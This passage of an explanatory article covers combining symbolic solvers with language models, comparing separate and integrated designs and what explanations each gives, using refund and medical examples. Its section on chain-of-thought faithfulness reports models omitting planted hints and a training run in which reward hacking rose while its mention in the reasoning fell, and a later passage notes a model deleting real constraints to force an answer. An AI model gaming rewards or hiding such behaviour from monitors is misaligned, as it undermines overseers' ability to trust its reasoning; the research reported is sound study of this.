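# Combining symbolic reasoning with language models so their outputs can be explained: separate ("principled") and integrated designs

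## What does it mean to combine a symbolic reasoner with a language model?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with programs that work on explicit facts and rules. The field dates back to the early 1990s. Much of its recent work pairs a symbolic reasoner with a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The language model can handle ordinary, loosely worded language, but it does not reliably show how it reached an answer. The symbolic reasoner needs its input in a formal notation, but it can list the facts and rules that led to its conclusion. People combine the two partly to improve accuracy and partly in the hope of getting explanations with the answers. Whether they get an explanation, and what it explains, depends a good deal on how the reasoner and the model are connected.

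### The two components

A symbolic reasoner, or solver, derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules by fixed logical steps. Well-known examples are Z3, which tests whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, the logic-programming systems Prolog and Clingo, and Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. The 1999 survey *Hybrid Neural Systems*, by McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, gives the example of a rule that switches an alarm on if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or if it is above 70. Given this rule and the facts that the temperature is 65 and rising, a solver returns "alarm on" and can also return the part of the rule it used.

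Logicians call this entailment, which means that the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. Z3 establishes it by adding the opposite of the conclusion ("alarm off") to the rule and the facts, searching for a way to make all of them true at once, and finding none.

If the temperature is 65 and falling, nothing follows about the alarm, not even that it is off, because the rule only covers when to switch it on. Prolog and Clingo can treat whatever they fail to derive as false, so there the alarm would count as off, but this is a convention that users have to be aware of. McGarry and colleagues use the example to show how brittle rules are. Someone has to foresee every combination of conditions, which nobody does in practice.

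The facts often come from a knowledge graph, which stores them in the form subject, relation, object. A medical one might hold "this patient, reacted to, penicillin" and "amoxicillin, is a kind of, penicillin". Given the rule that a patient should not get any kind of a drug they have reacted to, a solver will derive that this patient should not get amoxicillin. The explanation consists of the two facts and the rule that led to this conclusion, so a doctor who disagrees can point to the fact that is wrong.

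A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The program around it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt contains the alarm rule and the temperature, a current model will almost certainly write the right answer, but that doesn't guarantee that it applied the rule to get there.

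Developers shape these probabilities in stages, and two of the later ones come up often in work on solvers. In supervised fine-tuning, people or programs supply prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the network's weights to make each token of the answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score. A solver could write the example answers for fine-tuning or compute the scores for reinforcement learning.

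Most current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output. If the training reward depends only on the final answer, an invented chain of thought that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

### Why the written reasoning is not enough

A model's chain of thought may not be a true account of how it reached its answer, so it can't simply replace the solver as a source of explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, collects the evidence for this. In one case, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"). When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described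 the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Most of the measurements use a planted hint. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question without and then with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keeps the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. An honest explanation of those choices should mention the hint. An early test of this kind, which Barez and colleagues cite, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

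In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same sort of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The exact percentages depend on how the answers are classified. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that differed by almost 13 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, at about fifty points, so the variation between models looks real. Some chains of thought are much more faithful than others, so calling them all unfaithful is too blunt. However, a reader who sees only one answer cannot tell how faithful its chain of thought is.

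A result from October 2026 is more troubling because it concerns how training affects the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal applied to the chain of thought as well as the result. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so Google attributes the change to the training pressure on the reasoning. This was only one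 small run, but anyone judging that model by its chain of thought would have wrongly concluded that hacking had declined.

None of this makes the chain of thought worthless. Barez and colleagues want people to go on using it for communication and monitoring, and they mention a warning from other researchers that hint tests can overstate the problem. What they object to is treating it as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the technique do so in a way that their main claims depend on. Among the medical papers it was 14 out of 35. (A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the papers from excerpts, so these are rough figures.)

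The distinction between symbols and data in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the appeal of the solver. A symbol must stand for something in the world and combine with other symbols by formal rules, and there must be operations that turn it into new symbols that also stand for something. A proof trace meets these conditions, but running text does not, and the paper classes it as data along with images and numbers. Fixed operations lead from one line of a proof to the next, and anyone can repeat them. No such operations connect the sentences in a chain of thought, though it may look like a proof to a reader.

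### What counts as an explanation

Writers in this area use some terms loosely, which causes some problems. Barez and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the causes at work in the computation. It can be idealised and omit individual multiplications, as long as it includes the factors that mattered and relates them correctly.

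Barez and colleagues break this down into four requirements. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. No critical cause may be missing. And the reasoning should be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, yet they later call all four jointly necessary. It seems better to keep soundness separate from the other three, because an explanation that exposes a mistake still works as an explanation.

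Explainability is how feasible it is to get faithful explanations for a given system. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" as a synonym. Transparency is a broader term for how much people can see of how a system works, including its data, rules and parts. A system can be fairly transparent and still not explain a particular answer. For example, if a company publishes every rule it used in training, outsiders learn something about the system, but a patient still doesn't know why it advised against amoxicillin.

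A symbolic explanation is an account of an answer in explicit symbols, such as a proof, a list of the rules used, a counterexample or a path through a knowledge graph. The term describes only the form of the account, so a symbolic explanation is not necessarily faithful.

### Separate and integrated designs

The names for the two designs come from Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*. The paper mainly sets out a research agenda for keeping citizens in control of their data and of the AI services that use it, in the context of the European Union's AI Act. In its running example, health care, patients keep personal knowledge graphs of their conditions, treatments and reactions, and doctors keep their own graphs. Communities pool parts of both, and companies or public bodies negotiate for access to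 train models. One of the paper's research questions is how to make AI accountable for its decisions, and explainable neuro-symbolic AI is among the foundations it proposes.

In one sentence of their background section, Ibáñez and colleagues write that builders of neuro-symbolic systems must decide when and how to combine the neural and symbolic components. They give two examples: a "principled integration", which combines them while "maintaining a clear separation between their roles and representations", and an "integrated" design, such as "a symbolic reasoner integrated into the tuning process of an LLM". "Principled" sounds like praise and implies that the other design is unprincipled, so "separate" is a better word for systems in which the language model and the solver keep distinct roles and representations. "Integrated" still suits systems in which symbolic reasoning enters the model's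 tuning or internal structure.

The passage also claims that neuro-symbolic systems "may empower explainability" because these combinations may enable symbolic reasoning. The symbolic explanations a system derives would show how it works, making it more transparent. The passage offers no experiment to support this claim, which is about neuro-symbolic systems in general. It does not say that either design explains better than the other, or even that both provide explanations.

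The health scenario shows why that matters. Suppose a patient asks about amoxicillin, and an assistant consults the patient's knowledge graph and uses a solver to derive its advice. People can inspect the two facts and the rule behind the advice, and if the penicillin entry is a clerical error, correcting it changes the advice. Suppose instead that a company has tuned a model on what such graphs contain and what follows from them. The model may give the same advice, perhaps just as reliably, but it doesn't store the penicillin fact as a separate entry, and correcting the graph has no effect on the model until somebody trains it again. A claim about symbolic explanations is therefore unlikely to be true of both systems in the same sense.

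### Older ways of dividing the field

Long before language models arrived, McGarry and colleagues sorted hybrid systems into three groups. In a unified system, a neural network does everything, including work normally given to rules. A transformational system (some later writers say "translational") converts rules into a network, or a network back into rules. A modular system keeps networks and rule bases as self-contained modules that pass information to each other. In 1999 the vast majority of hybrid systems were modular, mainly because such systems were powerful and fairly easy to build. The separate design is a modular system with a language model as one of the modules. The integrated design does not fit neatly into any one group. It resembles a unified system because a network does the reasoning, and a transformational system because something symbolic went into that network.

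In an invited address in 2020, the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed six types of neuro-symbolic system, which the field now commonly uses as shorthand. Course slides from Arizona State University, *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022), describe the early ones. Type 1 is ordinary deep learning on language, in which a network takes in symbols and outputs symbols. In type 2, a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. In type 3, a network turns raw input into symbols for a symbolic reasoner to process. Types 4 and 5 use symbols in training, either as example pairs (type 4) or as rules that inform the learning (type 5). Researchers do not agree on what type 6 means, and van Bekkum and colleagues declined to interpret it.

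The types are not sharply separated. The Arizona State slides give AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of type 2, because a tree search calls a network to evaluate positions. Van Bekkum and colleagues call AlphaGo a classic example of a pattern that they match to type 3.

They propose a kit of modular design patterns. They count "15+" patterns, while Ibáñez and colleagues, who cite the kit alongside their distinction, count 17. Patterns 6b, 7 and 10 are the most directly relevant to solvers. In pattern 6b, a trained model produces symbols and a reasoner then draws conclusions from them. In pattern 7, symbolic knowledge guides training, for example through a penalty that grows the more the network's outputs violate a set of rules. In pattern 10, a network learns to imitate a reasoner from the reasoner's inputs and results.

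In pattern 5a, a trained model produces an answer, and a symbolic system then constructs a justification for it from background knowledge. Van Bekkum and colleagues stress that this justification has no connection with the inner workings of the model. It explains why the answer would be reasonable, but not how the model produced it. Cleanly separating the two roles is therefore not enough for a faithful explanation.

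The original set of design patterns could not describe language models. De Boer, Smit and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for LLM-based Neuro-Symbolic Systems* that it only allowed a model to infer symbols or further models, whereas a language model takes in text and produces more text. They therefore added a pattern for inferring data from data. This step is where the difficulty lies in any combination with a solver, because the language model outputs text, and something has to turn that text into symbols or check that it is already a well-formed set of them.

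### Two questions inside one distinction

Surveys that deal specifically with language models tend to sort designs by more than one criterion. *Advancing Symbolic Integration in Large Language Models* (Rani, Mishra and Thakker, 2025) reviews 177 studies and uses four criteria, including the stage at which the symbolic part comes in (pre-training, fine-tuning, inference and so on) and, separately, how tightly it is coupled to the model. (It counts knowledge graphs themselves as "symbolic solvers", a broader use of the term than the one here.) By contrast, Ibáñez and colleagues describe one of their two designs by its parts, which have distinct roles and representations, and the other by when the solver does its work, which is during tuning. Whether the solver takes part in training is a separate question from whether explicit symbols are still there when the finished system runs.

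Each question can have either answer, which gives four combinations. The table applies them to the patient who asks about amoxicillin.

| Combination | Solver takes part in training? | Explicit symbols at run time? | Where the advice comes from | What the patient can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | No | No | The model's weights | A chain of thought, which may omit what mattered |
| Solver at run time only | No | Yes | The model translates the question, and the solver derives the advice | The facts and rules behind this piece of advice |
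| Solver in training only | Yes | No | Weights that the solver's examples or scores helped to shape | A chain of thought, and perhaps the rules used in training |
| Solver in both | Yes | Yes | A model that has learned to work with the solver calls on it for the advice | The facts and rules behind this piece of advice |

"Solver at run time only" is the separate design in its pure form, and "solver in training only" is the integrated design in its pure form. The last row fits both descriptions because the solver takes part in tuning, but the roles and representations remain distinct when the system runs. DeepProbLog, an older system, is an example. It learns to add handwritten digits by recognising each digit and leaving the addition to a logic program. The logic program helps to train the recogniser and is still there when the trained system runs. Kautz's type 3 covers both this system and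 one whose network was trained without the logic, so a system's type does not determine its row.

For explanation, the run-time column matters more than the training column, because a particular answer can only have a derivation if there are symbols at run time to derive it from. The training column matters for other things, such as how often the model answers correctly or how well it translates a question into the solver's notation.

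Even so, a "yes" in the run-time column means only that symbols are present at run time. Pattern 5a would get one, although its symbols play no part in producing the answer. Logic Tensor Networks, which van Bekkum and colleagues discuss, are a borderline case. They turn logical formulas into arrays of numbers inside a network. The structure of the logic survives in some form, but a patient could hardly read it. We therefore have to check whether a given system's answer depends on the symbols and whether a person can inspect them.

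The word "faithful" also has another meaning when applied to a formalisation, the translation of ordinary text into a language that a solver can process. A formalisation is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original, whereas an explanation is faithful if it reports the process that produced the answer. Either can be faithful without the other. For example, the patient's file might read "rash after penicillin at age four, probably viral", which the language model translates as "reacted to penicillin". The solver then derives the warning against amoxicillin and prints its proof. The proof is a faithful explanation of the solver's conclusion because it shows the steps that produced it. But the formalisation is not faithful, because it omits the doctor's "probably viral", and checking the proof cannot restore that information.

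## How does a system that keeps the two apart reach an answer and explain it?

In most systems with a separate design, a language model first translates the question and the relevant text into formal statements. A solver then derives what follows from them, and a program or another call to the model puts the result into ordinary language. If the solver cannot process the statements, the model receives the error message and tries again. The solver also provides the explanation, which may be a derivation, a list of the premises it needed or, when the conclusion does not follow, a counterexample.

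### A refund question from start to finish

Suppose Ana asks an airline's assistant whether her fare is refundable, and the assistant has four premises to work with:

- P1: Every flexible fare bought more than 24 hours before departure is refundable.
- P2: Ana's fare is flexible.
- P3: Ana bought it three days ahead.
- P4: Ana paid by card.

The model's prompt usually describes the formal language and shows a few sample translations. The model then has to settle on a vocabulary. Here *a* stands for Ana's fare, and Hours(x) is the number of hours between the purchase of fare x and departure. Flexible(x), Card(x) and Refundable(x) mean that x is flexible, that the buyer paid by card and that x is refundable. In first-order logic, which can make statements about every object of a kind, the premises and the query become:

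```
P1:     ∀x ((Flexible(x) ∧ Hours(x) > 24) → Refundable(x))
P2:     Flexible(a)
P3:     Hours(a) = 72
P4:     Card(a)
Query:  Refundable(a)
```

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then", and ¬, which appears in the next step, means "not". Even this small translation takes some interpretation. The model took "it" in P3 to mean the fare and converted three days to 72 hours. If the model had written 3 instead of 72, Ana would have got the wrong answer even though the solver made no mistake.

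As in the alarm example, the solver tests whether the query follows by adding its negation, ¬Refundable(a), and looking for a way to make all five statements true. P1 applies to every fare, so if Flexible(a) is true and Hours(a) is over 24, then Refundable(a) is true. P2 supplies the first condition, and P3 supplies the second, since 72 is more than 24. Refundable(a) must therefore be true, which contradicts the added statement. The five statements are unsatisfiable, so the four premises entail that the fare is refundable. The solver can print these steps as a proof.

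The opposite test, which adds Refundable(a) instead of its negation, is also worth running. Here the solver finds a solution (a flexible, refundable fare, bought 72 hours ahead and paid for by card), which shows that the premises don't contradict each other. If a mistranslated clause had put ¬Refundable(a) among the premises, both tests would have come back unsatisfiable, because contradictory premises entail everything. A system that ran only one test would then have "proved" whatever claim it tested.

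The proof uses P1, P2 and P3, but in a long contract it may be hard to see which clauses mattered. An unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own, gives a shorter answer. The core is minimal if removing any one of its statements ends the contradiction. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) finds a minimal core by deletion filtering, which leaves out one statement at a time and drops it for good if the rest are still unsatisfiable.

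| Statement left out | Can the others all be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes, because no rule then makes the fare refundable | Keep |
| P2 | Yes, if the fare is not flexible | Keep |
| P3 | Yes, if Ana bought it 10 hours ahead | Keep |
| P4 | No | Drop |
| ¬Refundable(a) | Yes, if the fare is refundable | Keep |

The core consists of P1, P2, P3 and the negated query. The negated query was added only for the test, so the explanation for Ana is that her fare is flexible, that she bought it three days ahead and that the airline refunds such fares. Her payment by card is not part of the explanation. The procedure needs at most one solver call per statement, but it finds only one sufficient reason. If the airline also refunded every fare paid for by card, working down the list would drop P1, P2 and P3 and leave the card rule and P4 as the explanation, while working up from the bottom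 would give the same explanation as before. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees one would not know about the other.

Now take P3 away, so that nobody has told the system when Ana bought the fare. The solver adds ¬Refundable(a) again and this time finds a solution:

```
Flexible(a) = true    Card(a) = true
Hours(a) = 10         Refundable(a) = false
```

This is a counterexample because all the remaining premises are true in it but the fare is not refundable. P1 is true because its condition fails, since 10 is not more than 24. The solver can also find a case where the fare is refundable, because P1 doesn't rule out refunds on late purchases. The premises therefore entail neither the query nor its negation, and the answer is "uncertain". The counterexample is useful to Ana because it shows that the time of purchase is missing. The value 10 is arbitrary. The solver could return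 any value up to 24, even a negative one if no premise excludes negative hours, so someone has to pick out the part that matters.

A fixed template can produce the final reply when the result is just "true" or "uncertain". Other results take more work, and some systems have a language model write them up.

The repair loop handles statements the solver cannot run. If the model gave Flexible one argument in P2 and two in P1, a theorem prover would reject this, and the model would get the faulty formulas back with the error message. A well-formed mistake, such as writing 3 hours instead of 72, produces no error message, so the loop does not catch it. Sarkar returns the unsatisfiable core to the model instead of just "no solution", which stopped one weaker model from deleting genuine constraints until an impossible problem had an answer.

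### Four systems from 2023

Four papers established this pipeline in 2023, and they differ mainly in how much of the reasoning they leave to the solver. In the earliest, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (January 2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues wanted explanations that match how the answer was produced. Their model breaks a question into sub-questions in English and writes code for each one. An interpreter or planner then runs the code, which is in Python, Datalog (a logic-programming language) or PDDL (a language for planning problems), depending on the task. Because running the code produces the answer, the code is necessarily a faithful explanation of the step from code to answer. Lyu and colleagues do not claim this for the step from question to code.

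The guarantee doesn't cover the English sub-questions, the part most users can read, because nothing in the main experiments forces them to agree with the code beside them. The facts may also come from the model. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies the densities of pears and water as Datalog facts, and the program compares them. A reader can see that the answer depended on two densities but not where the numbers came from. The method was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, and Lyu and colleagues report relative gains from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on questions about family relationships.

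For Ana's fare, a program of this kind might be the single line `refundable = flexible and hours > 24`. The model has already found the right rule and worked out how to apply it, so Python only evaluates the line. In *SatLM* (May 2023), Ye, Chen and colleagues argued that this leaves the hard part, planning the solution, to the language model. In their system, the model only states the constraints, much like P1 to P4 above, and Z3 works out the steps. They used Z3 for problems ranging from school arithmetic to law-school logic questions.

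The change helped most on problems whose wording doesn't suggest an order of steps. On school maths problems that need systems of equations, SatLM scored 69.4%, against 43.4% when the same model wrote a program. On the wider collection these problems came from, a program can mostly follow the story, and the two methods scored about the same (71.8% and 72.7%). Z3 can also produce a proof of the answer on request. It can report that the constraints conflict or allow several answers, where an ordinary program can only crash. SatLM can then decline to answer, which is often right when the translation looks doubtful.

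*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), also from May, chooses a formal language to suit the problem. It uses the reasoner Pyke for if-then rules, the theorem prover Prover9 for first-order logic, a constraint solver for ordering puzzles, and Z3 for law-school questions. It also introduced the loop that sends error messages back for repair. Its headline gains with GPT-3.5, 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain of thought, are relative. Its average accuracy over five datasets was about 61%, compared with 41% for direct answers and 52% for chain of thought.

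Those averages include answers that no solver derived. When the formal version would not run, Logic-LM used chain of thought instead. With GPT-4, 79.9% of the translations ran on FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts wrote in natural English, but only 32.6% ran on the law-school questions. So about two thirds of the system's answers to the law-school questions came with ordinary written reasoning and no proof. Repair increased the share of law-school translations that ran to 39.8%, but it did not make the ones that ran more accurate. Pan and colleagues point out that a valid formula can still misrepresent the problem.

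*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) followed in October. It used only first-order logic and Prover9, but had the model translate each problem ten times, ran Prover9 on every translation, and took the most common answer. With GPT-4, it scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated deduction problems, and 72.5% on FOLIO. Chain of thought scored 75.3% on FOLIO, but the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with chain of thought, LINC missed more of the conclusions that did follow, but its "true" and "false" answers were more often right.

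Voting complicates the explanation somewhat. If seven of the ten translations lead to "true", there may be seven proofs, each from a different version of the premises. The vote determines the answer but not which version is the best reading of the text, so a system that displays a proof still has to choose one.

| System | Formal language | What runs it | What it can do about a doubtful translation |
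|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Python, Datalog or PDDL, with English sub-questions | Interpreter or planner | Generate many versions and take a vote |
| SatLM | Logical constraints in Python-like syntax | Z3 | Decline to answer if they conflict or allow several answers |
| Logic-LM | Four languages, chosen by type of problem | Pyke, Prover9, a constraint solver or Z3 | Send errors back, then fall back on chain of thought |
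| LINC | First-order logic | Prover9 | Take a vote over ten translations |

In their survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) treat Logic-LM and LINC as early solver-aided methods and put methods in which the model writes a program in a separate class. Faithful Chain-of-Thought belongs partly to both classes. When it uses Python, the model writes out the steps, but when it uses PDDL, the model only states a goal and the planner finds the steps.

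### What came after them

No single system has replaced these four. Their successors keep the pipeline and mostly try to improve the translation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) picks out CLOVER, which translates simple sentences first and then combines them, and VERUS-LM, which uses feedback from the reasoning engine to correct faulty statements. LTRAG retrieves similar worked translations for the model to follow, and according to *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) it improved on both Logic-LM and LINC. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks translations against a grammatical analysis of the sentence rather than using another language model as a judge. Researchers now also study which formal language to use, and *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compares four notations on the same problems with the same prompt styles.

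Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the earlier gains may no longer hold. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran three of the systems with five recent models, all smaller or cheaper ones except Grok 4.3. They also tested their own method, Hybrid Reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy over the five models, in per cent. Problems in ProverQA, the hardest set, take six to nine steps.

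| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.0 | 83.2 | 65.4 |
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 |
| CLOVER | 76.0 | 93.6 | 72.6 |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 |

None of the three older systems beats chain of thought on all three datasets. LINC is still excellent on ProofWriter, whose short, regular sentences are easy to formalise, but it has no advantage on FOLIO or ProverQA. Logic-LM does better than chain of thought on those two but worse on ProofWriter.

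Sarkar's results on 77 problems, such as seating plans and timetables, are less favourable to solvers. With the main model, Gemma 4 31B, chain of thought solved 98.7% correctly, while translation to Clingo with repair solved 89.6%. All of the translation method's errors were in staff scheduling, one of the seven kinds of problem, where the model failed to write the counting constraints correctly.

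He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, offer a rule of thumb that fits much of this. A solver helps when a problem leaves little implicit but requires a large search. Given one sample translation, the small CodeLlama-13B outperformed GPT-4o on hard logic-grid puzzles, where solvers have to backtrack repeatedly. Both models are old, and the size of search at which a solver starts to help has surely risen.

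Ana's question needs almost no search, and any current model would get it right unaided. For questions like hers, using a solver has to be justified by the proof, the core and the counterexample it can provide.

### Checking an answer the model has already given

In Hybrid Reasoning, the language model does the reasoning and a solver, Prover9, checks it. The model writes a proof as a list of steps, cites the premises or earlier steps that support each one, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. A second stage translates each step separately, uses Prover9 to check whether it follows from the premises or steps it cites, and discards it if it doesn't. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", Prover9 then tries to prove the conclusion, or its negation, from the premises and the remaining steps.

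When each step is checked separately, a bad translation spoils only that step and not the whole problem. On the three datasets in the table, 93% of the steps passed. The models' most common failure was stopping too soon. On ProverQA they answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the problems that had a definite answer. The final stage recovered many of these answers, but Prover9 could recover much of the same set from the premises alone, so the checked steps account for only part of the gain. Of the 52 wrong answers that the final stage produced, 41 came from contradictory translations, from which a prover can derive anything. The lead over Logic-LM is also clearer on average than for any particular model, since only one of the ten comparisons on FOLIO and ProverQA was significant on its own.

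The result is a weaker explanation than a full proof, because Hybrid Reasoning returns a model's verdict of "true" or "false" unchanged even when some of the steps behind it have failed. The share of steps that pass still helps indicate whether the verdict is right. On FOLIO, the models' own verdicts were right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did. But Canoğlu and Qara do not assume that the checked steps reflect the model's internal reasoning. A valid step shows that one statement follows from others, but the model may have reached its verdict another way.

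Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, on its Bedrock platform. A customer supplies a policy document, such as an airline's refund terms, and the service drafts formal rules from it for the customer to review. When a chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the terms of those rules, and a solver tests the answer against them. If a chatbot told Ana that her fare was not refundable, the check could show that the reply conflicts with P1, given P2 and P3. This is a good reason to reject the reply, but it does not explain why the chatbot gave it, because the solver runs only after the reply exists, as in van Bekkum and colleagues' pattern 5a.

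### When the explanation is a path through a graph

If the facts are in a knowledge graph, the explanation can often be a path through it. In the earlier medical example, the path connects the patient to amoxicillin through penicillin, and a doctor can understand it at a glance. The path is an explanation only together with the rule about related drugs, because another path might connect the patient to amoxicillin through a pharmacy that stocks it, which has no medical implications. Some explanations don't fit on a single path. Ana's refund depends on two separate facts about one fare, so her derivation branches.

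Lyu and colleagues' questions about family relationships show how a system builds such a path from text. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent turns up later. The language model extracts two links, that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter and that Vincent is Dorothy's son. A small reasoner has a table of rules for combining relations. It applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson and concludes that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson. For longer stories, it applies the rules repeatedly. Ye and colleagues tested SatLM on the same collection, with sample problems of up to three steps in the prompt and test problems of up to ten. SatLM scored 68.3%, compared with 40.8% for chain of thought.

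In that example the model creates the graph as it reads, so if it misreads a relationship, the graph gives a clear path to the wrong relative. A graph that people maintain over time can also record where each fact came from. Ibáñez and colleagues want systems to track the sources and data elements behind every output, and they ask how repeatability is affected when a dataset changes or disappears. They recall an old proposal by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, for an "Oh yeah?" browser button that would list reasons to trust a page. Popular browsers never adopted it, but a path with a source for every link would give users a similar, reasonable basis for trusting an answer.

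### A test with legal, scientific and medical rules

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, January 2026) combines extraction from text with a graph and expert rules. Experts define a subject's classes and relations (its ontology) in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and write if-then rules in SWRL, another web standard. A language model reads a case and fills in the facts, and a reasoner called Pellet then applies the rules.

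One of the three tasks is identifying hearsay, which in American law is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Suppose a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, to prove that he was. The model should record the statement, the fact that Susan made it out of court, what it asserts, the legal issue, and the fact that its truth would settle that issue. The rule requires all of these, so Pellet classifies the testimony as hearsay. If a witness repeats someone's remark only to prove that that person spoke English, the remark's truth doesn't matter, so one condition fails and the rule does not apply.

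All these facts remain in the graph, where a reviewer can query them and find any that are wrong. The model also writes a short justification for each fact. Pellet does not use these justifications, so they are no more reliable than any other reasoning a model writes.

The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes applying a given method to a given problem, and whether a statement about eligibility follows from a clinical trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test cases. In December 2025, Sadowski and Chudziak ran eleven models on them, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They also ran a version without Pellet, in which the model extracted the same facts and made the final decision itself. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases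 the system finds).

| Task | Sample answers in the prompt | Chain of thought | Extracted facts, rule reasoner decides | Extracted facts, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Scientific method | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| Trial eligibility | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| All three | 75.2 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 70.1 |

Overall, the version with the reasoner beat prompting with sample answers by 4.6 points, a statistically significant gain. Among the individual tasks, only the scientific one showed a significant gain, and plain chain of thought was marginally better on hearsay. Much of the improvement came from recall, which rose from 69.0% to 84.7%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 79.4%. Accuracy rose only 1.6 points. This suits screening, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but it isn't an improvement for every purpose. The method also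 relies on a capable model. Nine of the eleven models did better with it on average, while Claude 4.5 Haiku lost about six points.

Removing the reasoner, Pellet, lowered the overall score by 9.7 points and left the system worse than simple prompting, so breaking the task into facts did not help by itself. Yet the rules are only short lists of conditions that must all hold, which any of these models could check. Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that having the model make the extra decision adds errors. It seems that the models often did not base their decisions on the facts they had just extracted, whereas Pellet always does.

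The reasoner made the biggest difference on the trial task, but its derivation there explains little. The key condition in the rule is that the statement follows from the trial's criteria, and the language model decides whether it does. Pellet then classifies the statement as one that follows, so a reviewer gets a correct derivation in which the decisive step is a premise. The hearsay rule is more informative because it divides the question into parts that a lawyer would recognise and could dispute one by one.

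Sadowski and Chudziak also tested their system on a task they expected it to fail, diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, and no rule about symptoms can determine which one a patient has. The system's F1 score was 0.145, compared with 0.979 for a model simply shown a few examples.

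## How can symbolic reasoning be built into a language model's training?

Developers can also use a solver during training. They can have it generate worked solutions for the model to imitate, turn its rules into a penalty in the training objective, or use it to score the model's attempts. They can also build symbolic operations into the network. These methods differ in how much of the solver remains after training, and so in what Ana, or the patient asking about amoxicillin, could inspect.

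### Imitating a solver's derivations

In 2023, many freely available models could not reliably translate problems into statements that a solver could run. Vicuna-13B, for example, succeeded on only 17% of the problems in ProofWriter. In *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training such models, which they called LoGiPT, to write out a solver's reasoning themselves.

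To make the training data, they had GPT-4 translate logic problems into facts and rules for Pyke, the reasoner that Logic-LM also uses. Pyke normally returns only an answer, so they changed its source code to print every action: the rule it was applying, the value it gave to each variable, and any new fact that resulted. They discarded the problems that Pyke could not run and turned the rest into about 57,000 training conversations. In one of them, Dave is blue, furry and white, furry people are quiet, and anyone who is blue and quiet is green. The part of the log that concerns Dave's colour looks roughly like this:

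```
Use rule 1:  Furry(x) → Quiet(x)
Set x to:    Dave
New fact:    Quiet(Dave)
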